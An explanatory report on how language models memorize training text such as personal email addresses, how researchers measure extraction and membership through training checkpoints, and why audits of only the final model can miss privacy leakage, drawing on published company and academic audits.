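# Tracking memorization through training: why tests of a finished language model can miss privacy leakage

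## What memorization is, and how a production model is trained

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers train it on trillions of words of text, much of it from the web and some of it containing people's names, email addresses and phone numbers. Occasionally a model reproduces such a passage word for word. Researchers call the underlying effect memorization, and they usually test for it once, in the finished model. But training takes weeks or months, passes through many intermediate states, and often resumes after release. A small number of studies have therefore begun to track memorization during training to find out what a test at the end can miss.

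### Predicting the next token

Language models work on tokens, units of text that may be a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. A model consists of a large set of numbers, called weights, and the code that applies them. At each position in a text, the model uses its weights to assign a probability to every possible next token. Training adjusts the weights so that the token that actually came next becomes slightly more probable. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example of the unfinished sentence "Instead of turning left, she turned". Early in training, the model's continuations are largely random, but after it has trained on much more text, words like "right" or "around" become likely.

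Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of a whole passage. For a prompt p and a continuation y of n tokens,

q(y | p) = q(y₁ | p) × q(y₂ | p, y₁) × … × q(yₙ | p, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁).

Such products shrink quickly, so researchers add the logarithms of the probabilities instead. The sum is the log-likelihood of the text, and dividing it by n gives the mean per-token log-likelihood. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) used this score to follow thousands of documents through one stage of a model's training. If each token in a ten-token continuation has probability 0.9, the whole continuation has a probability of about 35% and a mean log-likelihood of −0.11. If each token has probability 0.1, the whole has a probability of one in ten billion and a mean of −2.30.

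At each step of training, the developer runs a batch of text through the model, computes which changes to the weights would have improved the predictions, and moves the weights a short way in that direction. The learning rate sets how far. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a model with about 120 billion weights, trained on 25 trillion tokens of text in batches of about 25 million tokens. The learning rate climbed over the first 200 billion tokens, stayed at its peak for most of the run, and fell over the last 5 trillion tokens to a hundredth of that peak. The weights therefore move in much smaller steps in response to a document near the end of such a run than to one in the middle, but there is also less later training to weaken that document's effect. It is not obvious in advance which of these differences matters more.

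A checkpoint is a copy of the model's weights saved at one moment in training. NVIDIA saved one every 1,000 steps, or about every 25 billion tokens, for a total of roughly a thousand. The model's trajectory is the sequence of states it passes through during training. A single text also has a trajectory, which is the sequence of its memorization scores across checkpoints.

### One email address

Suppose a post on a web forum ends with a plumber's email address, made up of the surname Okafor, the digits 4471 and the domain of a small firm. The post appears once in the training data, so the address has one exposure. The model has memorized the address if it assigns that text a higher probability than it would have if the developer had left the post out.

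The comparison in that definition matters because some personal data are easy to guess. If the firm builds every address from a first name and a surname, a model trained on its staff page could complete the plumber's address without any training on the post, but it could not infer 4471 that way. Researchers rarely have a model trained without the post, because making one means paying for a second training run. They often use a matched control instead, which is a comparable text that they know was not in training. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) argue in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles* that no claim of memorization is valid without some baseline of this sort.

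A model can memorize text without storing a copy of it. OpenAI stresses that its models keep no copies of their training text, only adjusted weights, but those weights can make a particular string far more likely than it would otherwise be.

Extraction means getting the model to output memorized text by prompting it. For example, someone types the opening lines of the forum post, and the model continues with the address. A text can be memorized and still be practically impossible to extract. Cooper and colleagues found evidence that Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, had memorized passages covering 68.5% of the novel *The Da Vinci Code*, but passages covering only 12.3% were nearly certain to come out word for word within 100,000 attempts. The other memorized passages were much more likely to come out than comparable text from outside the training data, but still too unlikely to appear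 in a realistic number of attempts.

In membership inference, unlike extraction, the investigator already has a text, such as the forum post, and tries to determine whether it was in the training data. Membership alone can be sensitive if the text is a post from a patients' support group, though it may matter little for a plumber's address. A failed extraction does not show that a text was absent from the training data, because much training text is never memorized, and some memorized text does not appear in response to the prompts the investigator tries.

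### The life of a production model

Pre-training is the longest stage and uses most of the text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the whole training process for a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, a research non-profit. The team pre-trained the models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, mostly crawled material, with a new collection of scientific PDFs. Crawling also collects personal data as a by-product. OpenAI acknowledges that a significant portion of online content concerns people, and says it excludes sites that aggregate personal data, filters the rest and removes duplicates. Even after removing duplicates, developers often repeat sources they rate highly, as Ettinger and colleagues did, so a model may train several times on an address that appears on a well-regarded page.

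A current commercial model draws on a longer list of sources. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists more than 10 trillion tokens of text, including pages that its crawler collected between about March 2013 and May 2026, data from partners, synthetic text from earlier models, and material that OpenAI and its vendors wrote for training. The data may also include interactions of ChatGPT and Codex users, subject to their privacy settings and opt-outs. The company does not say which stage of training uses each kind of data.

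The next stage, mid-training, is a shorter run on selected data while the learning rate falls to zero. For Olmo 3, it covered 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen code, mathematics and question answering, with some instruction data and written-out reasoning mixed in. NVIDIA's equivalent stage was far larger, taking up the last fifth of pre-training. The company shifted the mixture towards sources it considered high quality, such as Wikipedia, and its learning rate stopped a little above zero. Both developers then trained on very long documents so that their models could handle longer inputs. For Olmo 3, this added 50 or 100 billion tokens, depending on model size.

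Around this point many developers merge checkpoints, that is, they average the weights of several saved copies. In the simplest recipe, which *Extra-Merge* (2026) takes as its baseline, the last n checkpoints all count equally:

θ_merged = (1/n) × (θₜ + θₜ₋τ + … + θₜ₋₍ₙ₋₁₎τ),

where θₜ stands for the weights at step t and τ for the number of steps between checkpoints. The attraction is cost. *Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that merging checkpoints from a run with a constant learning rate can match a model whose learning rate had come down, without the extra training. The base model that NVIDIA sent on to post-training was itself a merge, over a window of 500 billion tokens.

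Merging checkpoints adds no data, but it makes memorization harder to track. The merged weights never occurred during training, so a score measured on the original checkpoints may not hold for the merged model. The checkpoints may also have been trained on different data. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) describes two mid-training runs on different 100-billion-token subsets, whose final checkpoints were then merged, and the same procedure for the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3. A document could therefore be in the training data of one checkpoint but not the other.

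Post-training turns this text predictor into an assistant. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model trains on example conversations and worked solutions. Preference training on pairs of better and worse answers may follow, and then reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and a program or another model scores them. The new data are demonstrations, comparisons and prompts, some from human workers and many synthetic. Developers can also train several models from one base model. Olmo 3's developers made one that reasons at length, one that answers directly, and a set post-trained by reinforcement learning alone.

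A company's final release may involve one set of weights or many. NVIDIA published the base model, the post-trained model and two compressed versions of it. Ettinger and colleagues released every intermediate checkpoint. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two products with identical weights and different safeguards. Anthropic does not publish the weights.

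Training rarely ends when a model is released. A refresh continues or repeats training with added, changed or removed data to make a new version. Olmo 3.1 Think, for example, came from a longer reinforcement learning run. A refresh may add recent web pages and new users' conversations, and may remove the data of people who have asked for deletion.

### Four claims about testing only the final model

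In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) observed that memorization analysis in academia and industry typically looks at only the final model, although production systems go through many stages and updates. Based on fine-tuning experiments with email addresses, they warned that this kind of test, a final-model audit, can create a "false impression of privacy". In *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly that a model is a snapshot of a process, and that watching the process would let developers change the data before the model memorizes sensitive content.

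Anthropic says that it generally tests several snapshots of a model, including intermediate versions, when it assesses catastrophic risks. The results in its system card come from the final snapshots unless it specifies otherwise.

At least four different claims travel under the heading of what a final-model audit misses.

1. One snapshot cannot show how much a model absorbed and lost. The plumber's address may have become much likelier right after its exposure and sunk back by the end, in which case the final weights look as though training had barely touched it. How common this is remains an empirical matter. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026), a study of the open Pythia models, suggests that most memorization mechanisms form early and that later training largely refines and maintains what is there. To the extent that this holds elsewhere,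 the endpoint preserves more of the history than the claim implies. And the claim alone does not establish any harm to the plumber, since text that is really gone cannot leak from the finished model.

2. The finished model may hold text that the test does not elicit. This is a complaint about the test rather than its timing. Better prompts, more attempts or direct measurement of probabilities could answer it without a single earlier checkpoint. Cooper and colleagues are explicit that a text's failure to pass their own test is no evidence against memorization.

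3. Text that is safe now may become extractable after further training. An audit can be entirely right about today's weights and go out of date when the developer refreshes the model or a customer fine-tunes it. The natural remedy is to repeat the audit after each round of training. Borkar and colleagues add that it should cover data from the whole training history, including stages long finished.

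4. Other checkpoints or versions may leak what this one does not. Borkar and colleagues saw models forget some addresses and pick up others throughout training, and suggest that the choice of which model to release may partly determine whose data come out. The size of this risk depends on access. Anyone can download the intermediate Olmo 3 checkpoints, whereas the unreleased checkpoints of a closed company are a danger mainly through its own staff or through theft.

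Only the first claim strictly requires measurements during training. The others call for better tests, repeated tests, or tests of more models, all of which a company could run on finished weights.

The claims are easy to confuse because the same observation can fit more than one of them. Suppose one version of a model does not output the address under a fixed set of prompts, and the next version does. The address may already have been in the earlier version's weights, even though those prompts did not elicit it. Or the further training may have added the missing information, for example through other addresses with the same surname. Telling these apart requires resuming training from the earlier checkpoint on different text.

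## How researchers test a finished model for memorized text

### Prompting with the training text

The most common test, called discoverable extraction, gives the model the beginning of a training text and checks whether it produces the rest. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) set out a version that became standard. The tester splits a passage from the training data into a prefix and a suffix, then prompts the model with the prefix. The model continues by greedy decoding, which means it chooses the most probable token at every step, so the same prompt always gives the same output. The passage counts as extractable only if the next 50 tokens, about 25 words in the paper's data, match the suffix exactly.

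For the plumber's email address, the prefix would be the forum post up to the address. The suffix would be much shorter than 50 tokens, perhaps ten, so a match would be harder to interpret.

Carlini and colleagues tested the GPT-Neo models, which their developers had trained on the Pile, a public collection of about 800 gigabytes of text. Checking all of it would have taken over 30 years on one graphics processor, so they drew samples, deliberately including many passages that occur repeatedly. With 50 tokens of prefix, 33% of the sampled passages were extractable from the largest model, compared with 65% with 450 tokens. Neither figure is an estimate for the Pile as a whole, because the samples included so many repeated passages. But the longer prompt roughly doubled the amount of memorization that the test found in the same model.

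The text before the prefix can also affect the result. *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (2026) compared prefixes on their own with the same prefixes placed after other retrieved text. The set of passages that looked exposed depended considerably on the added text when prefixes were 32 tokens long, but was more stable at 128 tokens.

An auditor who holds the training data therefore has an advantage over most outsiders, because someone who has never seen the forum post cannot prompt the model with its first 450 tokens. Carlini and colleagues thought a proper audit would probably need such prompts, since they knew of no other way to find the less accessible memorized text.

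Researchers can instead use prompts unrelated to any particular training text and search the whole training corpus for the model's outputs. In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) did this for three models with public training data: Comma, a Danish-language descendant of it, and OLMo 3 32B. They counted outputs containing a stretch of at least 50 tokens that also occurs in the training data. Such stretches appeared in 0.4–0.9% of outputs when the prompts were everyday sentences, 1.4–2.8% when they were sentences close in subject to the training data, and 9.0–13.6% when they were real training prefixes.

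With no prompt, the figure ranged from 1.9% to 41.4% (for OLMo 3). Most of this was text that occurs many times, such as software licences, code and templates. But duplication does not explain all of the memorization, because 6.6% of Comma's unprompted outputs contained a long stretch that occurs only once in its training data, compared with 5.1% of its outputs when prompted with real prefixes. These were all base models, and post-training may raise or lower the rates.

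A company can use unrelated prompts to learn something about what ordinary users might come across by accident. They work poorly for checking on one plumber, because nothing in them leads the model towards the post. Even with real prefixes, only 1.0–2.2% of outputs gave the true 50-token continuation of the prefix's own document. Most of the long matches came from other documents.

### Counting attempts

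Many products sample each token at random according to its probability instead of using greedy decoding, and a user who does not get an answer can try again. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) therefore replaces the yes-or-no result with p_z, the probability that a single sampled attempt produces the whole suffix. This is the product of token probabilities from the previous section, adjusted for the sampling rule. The tester can calculate it without generating any text, by running the prefix and suffix through the model once and multiplying the probabilities of the suffix tokens.

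The chance that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − p_z)ⁿ. To have at least one success with probability p, someone therefore needs

1 − (1 − p_z)ⁿ ≥ p, which gives n ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − p_z).

If each of the 50 tokens in a suffix has probability 0.95, the whole suffix has probability 0.95⁵⁰, or about 0.077, per attempt. For a 90% chance of generating the suffix at least once, the number of attempts, n, must be at least log(0.1) / log(0.923), which is about 28.8, so 29 attempts are enough.

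A greedy test would find this suffix on the first attempt, since a token with probability 0.95 is always the first choice. Suppose a second suffix has 49 tokens with probability 0.99 and one with probability 0.4, and at that position another token has probability 0.5. Greedy decoding picks the other token, so the test records a failure. Yet a single sampled attempt produces the second suffix with probability 0.24, and nine attempts are enough for a 90% chance of producing it. The greedy test therefore misses the second suffix, even though it is easier to obtain by sampling than the first.

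Hayes and colleagues found a real case of this in Pythia 12B. For one passage, the model ranked 49 of the suffix's 50 tokens as most likely and the remaining one as second most likely. Greedy decoding produced the wrong token at that point and did not return to the passage, but sampling produced the entire suffix in 16.2% of attempts.

The researchers then tested 10,000 emails from the bankrupt energy company Enron, which are part of the Pile. For Pythia 2.8B, the greedy rate was 1.3% and the rate with unlimited attempts was 9.04%. For Pythia 12B, the rates were 3.07% and 16.07%. Even with unlimited attempts, the rates stayed below 100% because the researchers sampled only from the 40 most probable tokens at each step, so a suffix containing any less probable token could never appear. The method also changed which of two similarly sized models looked safer. Pythia 1B had a higher greedy rate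 than GPT-Neo 1.3B, but a lower rate under sampling at any number of attempts.

Greedy decoding can also overstate the risk. When testers counted only suffixes that were 99.9% certain to appear, the sampling rate for Pythia 2.8B took about 169 attempts to match the greedy rate. A company that strictly limited repeated queries might reasonably consider the greedy figure pessimistic. For personal data, though, even a small chance of success may be too much, because an attacker can often check guesses, for example by writing to each of a few dozen candidate addresses for the plumber.

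### How probable is probable enough?

Given enough attempts, a model will produce many strings it never trained on. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) counts a passage as extracted once the model's probability of producing it reaches a threshold that researchers have to choose.

Earlier studies did check for lucky guesses. Carlini and colleagues gave their prompts to GPT-2, which had been trained on different data. It completed about 6% of the passages, mostly number sequences and common phrases, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size. Hayes and colleagues used spam emails from outside the training data. They found that 0.3% of the spam emails had a 90% chance of appearing within 500,000 attempts, compared with 4.4% of the Enron emails. These comparisons make it unlikely that guessing explains the overall results, but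 they do not establish how probable a particular passage must be before it counts as memorized.

Cooper and colleagues turned the comparison into a formal test. Their candidates were 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries dated between January 2021 and December 2023, all in the training data of OLMo 2 32B, an earlier model from the Allen Institute for AI. Their matched controls were 5,000 passages from entries dated 2024, after that data ended. Both groups had prefixes and suffixes of the same length and went through the same scoring procedure. Each candidate s then receives a conformal p-value, which depends only on its rank among the N controls:

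p̂(s) = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high as s) / (N + 1).

If s were just another passage from outside the training data, its score would be equally likely to fall at any rank among the 5,001, so it would land in the top five about 0.1% of the time. A tester who accepts a false-positive rate of 0.1% can therefore use the fifth-highest control score as the threshold and claim memorization only for candidates that score above it. A candidate passes if four controls score at least as high, which gives a p-value of 5/5,001, but fails if five do, because 6/5,001 is slightly more than 0.1%. The lowest false-positive rate that 5,000 controls allow is 1/5,001, so a stricter test requires more controls.

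The comparison shows that short suffixes can be misleading under greedy decoding. OLMo 2 32B reproduced 7.54% of the 10-token training suffixes, but also 1.84% of the non-training ones. The second rate is about 24% of the first, so about 24% of the apparent extractions were false positives. These matches were still in the training data, but the same procedure would produce about as many on text the model never trained on. The rates don't show which matches are the false positives. With 50-token suffixes, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the only non-training match turned out to contain training text.

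Under sampling, keeping the false-positive rate at 0.1% meant counting a 10-token suffix as memorized only if its probability was above 0.95, while a 50-token suffix needed only about nine in a million. Hardly any unfamiliar 50-token passage reaches even that level, so a tiny probability can be good evidence of memorization. After subtracting the false-positive rate, Cooper and colleagues estimated that the test identified 2.64% of the 50-token suffixes as memorized but only 1.06% of the 10-token ones, even though the model reproduced the short ones far more often.

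This is awkward for personal data, much of which is short. But digits like 4471 are much harder to guess than an ordinary Wikipedia phrase. Fair controls for the plumber's address would be addresses of the same format in forum posts written after the training data ends. A threshold based on these controls might be far below 0.95, so a tester who used the Wikipedia threshold could miss a real leak.

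Controls also help testers catch prompts that give the answer away. Cooper and colleagues asked the chat version of OLMo 2 32B to repeat passages that they supplied in the prompt. It repeated 70.1% of the training passages and 70.6% of passages that were not in the training data. A tester who tried only training passages might have reported an extraction rate of 70%. Because the two rates are nearly the same, they are not evidence of memorization.

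*A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) proposes an alternative that needs less computation. It divides the probability of the suffix after its prefix by its probability without the prefix. Famous names such as "United States of America" get a low ratio because they are likely even without the prefix. However, a prefix can make a suffix predictable for reasons other than memorization. For example, the first half of an alphabetical list makes the second half much more probable, whether or not the model trained on that list. Using similar lists as controls would reveal this problem.

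### Why a failed test is weak evidence

The procedure limits only how often a tester wrongly claims memorization, so a passage that stays below the threshold may still be memorized. Suppose that training on a post raised the probability of a 50-token passage from one in a trillion to one in ten million. The model has memorized the passage, because training made it 100,000 times as probable. But its probability is still below the threshold of about nine in a million, so the tester can't claim memorization. A different prefix might raise the probability of the same passage above the threshold.

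Controls that contain training text can make a test underestimate memorization. New Wikipedia entries sometimes reuse old text, and a control that does so may score high and raise the threshold for every candidate. Cooper and colleagues found 12 such passages among their 5,000 controls. Removing them raised the estimated memorization rate for 50-token suffixes, at the strictest threshold, from 0.44% to 3.06%.

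The opposite error is also possible. If the 2024 entries are less predictable than the older ones for reasons unrelated to training, such as unfamiliar events, the threshold will be too low and the true false-positive rate will be higher than the stated one. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that some mismatch can remain however carefully a tester selects the controls.

### Testing for membership

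Membership inference usually starts with a passage's mean per-token log-likelihood, and it does not require the model to generate any text. Researchers measure the log-likelihood in nats per token when they use natural logarithms. An increase of 0.02 nats per token makes each token about 2% more probable on average, which makes a 50-token passage about 2.7 times as probable and a 1,000-token passage nearly 500 million times as probable.

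On its own, this score mostly reflects how predictable the text is. A standard software licence will score higher than an unusual poem, regardless of which one was in the training data. Some methods try to correct for this using only the tested model. One compares the score with how much zlib, a general-purpose compression program, can shrink the text. Another, called Min-K%, averages over only the least probable tokens. Banaei and colleagues found that such scores did little better than chance when the documents inside and outside the training data were equally difficult.

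Several earlier studies had reported much better results. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, point to a flaw in how those studies chose their texts. The studies used older texts as members of the training data and texts from after the training cutoff as non-members. The two groups differ in subject and wording, so a method could succeed by recognizing recent text without detecting membership.

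The stronger methods use reference models, which the tester trains in the same way as the target model but on different selections of data. In the likelihood ratio attack, or LiRA, some reference models train on the text in question and others do not. The tester records the score that each model gives the text and fits one bell curve to the scores from models trained on it, and another to the scores from the rest. The result for the target model is

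Λ = (density of its score on the "with" curve) / (density of its score on the "without" curve).

A value above 1 suggests that the text was in the training data. This test comes close to measuring memorization directly, as defined here, because it compares models trained with and without the same text. However, *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026) notes that reliable estimates typically take dozens of reference models, which requires a prohibitive amount of computation for a large model. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues trained more than 4,000 models to study the method, and the largest had only about a billion weights.

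Researchers commonly summarize the results with the AUC, the area under a curve that plots correct detections against false alarms. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen member of the training data scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than random guessing, and 1 is perfect. With 128 reference models, LiRA's AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699 on target models trained for one pass through their data, with no steady trend by model size. Repetition made detection easier, raising the AUC from 0.620 to 0.744 when one small model trained twice on half the data instead of once on all of it.

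A method can have a respectable AUC and still be useless for showing that a particular document was in the training data. Researchers therefore report the true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate, which is the share of members that score above a threshold exceeded by only 1% of non-members. In Banaei and colleagues' experiment with OLMo 2, an almost ideal reference model gave an AUC of 0.767, but only 3.8% of members exceeded that threshold. A test with these error rates, applied to 100,000 documents of which 1,000 had been in training, would flag 38 members and 990 non-members.

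*Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) similarly finds that LiRA's precision, the share of flagged texts that really were in the training data, drops substantially when few of the tested texts were in that data and the target model generalizes well. The scores remain useful for ranking texts by risk, which might be enough for a developer deciding what to examine first, but they would be weak evidence that a particular person's post was in the training data.

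Detecting that a text was in the training data also does not mean that anyone can extract it. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues examined the 1,000 texts with the highest LiRA scores for one model and found that 713 were members of the training set, but none was realistically extractable. Even the easiest to extract had only about a one in 100,000 chance of being produced on each attempt. By the formula above, extracting it with 90% probability would take about 230,000 attempts.

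### One set of weights

All of these methods test a single set of weights, as company audits usually do. LiRA needs many models, but it uses the extra ones only as a baseline for the model under test.

Such a test can miss a text that the model memorized at some point, either because the test was too weak to extract it or because the test was run at the wrong time.

The first reason clearly accounts for a good deal, since longer prefixes, repeated sampling and cleaner controls each multiplied the measured rate by between two and seven without any change to the model's weights.

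If later training has wiped out a document's effect, even a perfect test of the final weights will find nothing. There is some evidence that timing matters. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues found that texts from late in training tended to be easier to detect, and Banaei and colleagues, who scored 24 checkpoints, saw forgetting that the last checkpoint alone did not reveal. To distinguish a text the model has forgotten from one the test missed, researchers have to run more than one test and repeat each on several checkpoints. Even then, a falling score can mean either that the model has lost the text or that the prefix used in the test no longer brings it out.

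## What AI companies test and report

Since about 2022, some developers have published memorization rates with their new models. Google did this for PaLM and later for Gemini, including Gemini 1.5 in 2024. It also published rates for Gemma, a family of smaller models whose weights anyone can download, and Meta did so for Llama 3. These audits use forms of discoverable extraction on a sample of the company's own training data. Outsiders cannot repeat them because neither company publishes that data.

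### How Google and Meta ran their audits

Google used nearly the same procedure in *Gemma* (2024), *Gemma 2* (2024) and *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025). It prompted the model with 50 tokens of a training text and compared the next 50 tokens of output with the original. Google counted an output as exactly memorized if every token matched, and as approximately memorized if it was within a 10% edit distance, or about five changed, missing or extra tokens. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta counted only exact matches but varied the length of the prompt and output.

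| Report | Sample | Length tested | Exact-match rate | Personal data in memorized outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Gemma* | 10,000 documents from each corpus | 50 tokens | About the same as PaLM | None at the highest severity, some below it |
| *Gemma 2* | Uniform sample of the whole dataset | 50 tokens | Below 0.1% | None at the highest severity, 0.00026% below it |
| *Gemma 3 Technical Report* | Large sample spread across corpora | 50 tokens | Lower than all earlier Gemma and Gemini models | None at any severity |
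| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | Strings of varying frequency, weighted by prevalence | 50 and 1,000 tokens | 0.24–1.03% (50 tokens), 1.11–3.91% (1,000 tokens) | No figure |

These rates are not directly comparable. When Google tested Gemma on text that PaLM and its successor had both trained on, Gemma seemed to memorize far less than PaLM, but much of that text had never been in Gemma's training data. When Google instead estimated the rate across Gemma's own data, it was about the same as PaLM's. The choice of sample matters just as much, so the far higher rates that Carlini and colleagues measured on samples with a lot of repeated text are not comparable either.

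Meta tried to correct for repetition. It indexed every string of a given length in its data, sampled strings that occur at different frequencies, and weighted the results by how common each frequency group is. If 1% of the data is heavily repeated text that the model reproduces 30% of the time, and it reproduces the rest 0.2% of the time, the weighted average is about 0.5%. That average is a fair description of the whole dataset, but it greatly understates the risk for the repeated text and overstates it for the rest.

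Llama 3 70B is a real example of this. Its average rate for 50-token strings was 0.55%, yet *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* found that the model appears to have memorized most of several books, and some entirely. A 150,000-token novel makes up about a hundred-millionth of a 15-trillion-token training set, and the plumber's forum post makes up even less, so a model could memorize all of either one without visibly changing the average.

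Comparisons within one company's audits are more informative. The 50-token rate rose from 0.24% for the Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights to 1.03% for the one with 405 billion. On English text, the rate was 0.60% for Llama 3 70B, compared with 0.47% for Llama 2 70B on its own training data. Meta called the two generations roughly on par, although Llama 3's rate is more than a quarter higher.

Google's rates, by contrast, fell from one Gemma generation to the next, but the gap between exact and approximate matches varied. Approximate matching found about 50% more memorized text than exact matching in the first Gemma audit, sometimes no more for Gemma 2, and roughly 24 times as much on average for Gemma 3. An audit of Gemma 3 that counted only exact matches would have missed most of the text Google classified as memorized.

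Some of those near-matches may be text that any good model could have predicted. Cooper and colleagues would check this by measuring the match rate on comparable text from outside the training data, but none of the four audits reports that rate. The missing comparison probably matters little for ordinary prose when the test requires 50 exact tokens, since such matches rarely happen by chance. It matters more for approximate matches and for code, where Google found some of the highest match rates in Gemma 2.

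The audits can also underestimate memorization. In its first Gemma report, Google described discoverable memorization as a reasonable upper bound on a model's memorization. The measure may well exceed what an outsider without the training data could extract, but it is not an upper bound on what the weights retain or what repeated sampling could extract. Meta acknowledged in a footnote that its analysis did not cover inexact matches or other ways of searching for prompts.

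### Which weights, and whose data

Google stated in its first Gemma report that it tested the pre-trained models, and Meta's rates are also for pre-trained weights. Google did not specify which weights it tested in the later Gemma reports, but they were probably also pre-trained, because it followed its first procedure for Gemma 2 and the Gemma 2 procedure for Gemma 3.

The pre-trained weights are a finished product in that both companies published them and developers can download and query them directly. But the assistants that most people use have also gone through post-training. For those assistants, the tested weights are an intermediate checkpoint, and the audit doesn't cover the last part of training.

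None of the four audits describes a sample of post-training data either. That data is much smaller than the pre-training data, but it can be more personal. Google's post-training data for Gemma 2 included the prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of real people's conversations with chatbots. Meta's safety training relied mainly on examples written by people working for its data vendors. Google filtered its post-training data for certain personal information, which should reduce the risk, but filtering doesn't measure how much of that information remains.

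Even an audit that covered every training stage could test the later ones too little. Ettinger and colleagues drew the mid-training mixture for Olmo 3 from a new pool of data. The mixture contained about 236 million documents, but its 100 billion tokens are less than 2% of a training run of about 6 trillion tokens. If an auditor sampled prompts in proportion to each stage's size, fewer than 20,000 of a million would come from mid-training, so the auditor would have to sample that stage separately to learn much about it.

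### Looking for personal data

To check for personal data, Google ran the memorized outputs through Google Cloud Sensitive Data Protection, a program that looks for patterns such as phone numbers and email addresses. The program assigns each match one of three severity levels. It does not use context, so it flags many harmless strings, and Google concluded that it had likely overestimated the amount of personal data.

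That is true of the outputs that Google scanned, but it scanned only those that counted as memorized. If the model, prompted with the forum post, produced the plumber's address correctly but reworded the 40 tokens around it, the output would differ from the original by far more than 10%. It would not count as memorized, so Google would not scan it.

A test can also miss a private detail because of where it appears in a document. In the first Gemma audit, Google used the first 50 tokens of each document as the prompt and tested only tokens 51 to 100. An address at the end of a 300-token post would not have been tested.

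The 0.00026% figure for Gemma 2 is also hard to interpret. Google describes it as the share of memorized data that contains lower-severity personal information, which would be about one memorized output in 385,000. With a memorization rate below 0.1%, finding even one such output would take more than 385 million prompts. The figure makes more sense as a share of all prompts tested, but then it does not show how often memorized text contains personal data.

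A scan of this kind is a reasonable way to find out whether a model gives out personal details on a large scale, but it can't establish much about a particular person, because the sample will almost certainly miss their data. In *VaultGemma* (2025), Google tested about a million samples on a model with one billion weights, trained on the same 13-trillion-token dataset as Gemma 2 27B. If those samples were spread evenly over the dataset, the chance that any given word fell within a tested output would be about one in 260,000.

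### A guarantee instead of a sample

Google found no exact or approximate memorization in VaultGemma, although the same test detected some in every other Gemma model. On its own, this result doesn't rule out rare memorization. If three samples in every million were memorized, a test of a million prompts would have about a 5% chance of finding none. At that rate, 13 trillion tokens cut into sequences of 1,024 tokens would include about 38,000 memorized sequences.

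But the case for VaultGemma does not rest mainly on the test. Google trained the model with differential privacy, a method that limits how far any one training sequence can move the weights and adds random noise to each update. Let A(D) be the model that results from training on dataset D, and let D′ be the same dataset with one sequence blanked out. Then for any set S of possible models,

Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ,

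and the same holds with D and D′ exchanged. Google's values were ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. One sequence can therefore make any outcome at most about 7.4 times as likely, apart from the tiny δ. The calculation covers every noisy update, so the limit applies to intermediate checkpoints as well as the final weights. No audit of sampled text offers that.

The guarantee weakens when text is repeated, because it protects each 1,024-token sequence separately and Google's data mixture could include the same document up to seven times. For seven copies, the factor of e² becomes e¹⁴, or about 1.2 million, which is hardly a limit. The method also greatly reduces performance. Google estimated that VaultGemma was about as useful as ordinary models from five years earlier, which helps explain why companies do not train their leading models this way.

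### What the newer reports contain

Google published memorization rates for earlier generations of Gemma, but *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) gives none. It describes filtering the training data to remove certain personal information and to reduce the risk of recitation. Outsiders can run some tests themselves, since Google DeepMind released both pre-trained and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 4. But without access to the training data, they can test only texts that they already have reason to suspect were in it.

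Companies with closed models disclose information about training data more readily than information about what the models memorized. OpenAI's training-data summary for GPT-6 Astra also applies to all later releases in the model's lifecycle. The plumber can learn from it that the company crawled public web pages, but not whether the model or a later version memorized his address. Closed developers have no technical reason to withhold memorization rates, since Google included Gemini models in its Gemma 3 comparison without releasing their weights.

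Some open developers continue to report memorization. In *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), the Latvian company Tilde broke its results down by language and type of data. It measured how many words and character sequences each output shared with the original, and how many word edits separated the two. Scores were higher for code and for documents that contain the same content in two languages, which Tilde attributed to the predictable structure of such texts. It then examined the highest-scoring documents individually. Several were texts of about 75 words whose outputs covered the same subject but did not copy the original. A company that published only an average would have counted these as possible memorization or missed them.

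Apertus, a pair of models from the Swiss universities EPFL and ETH Zurich and the country's supercomputing centre, is the most extensive of the open efforts. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team tried to prevent memorization during pre-training with a variant of the Goldfish objective, which leaves some tokens out of the calculation that adjusts the weights. The model still reads those tokens but is not directly trained to predict them, so it tends to make mistakes when reciting a passage. The paper reports that this suppressed verbatim recall even for text that the model had trained on 128 times.

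It is less clear how well the method protects short strings. If it left out one token in fifty at random, a ten-token address would have no tokens left out about 82% of the time. The model could then learn the whole address even if it never reproduced the whole post.

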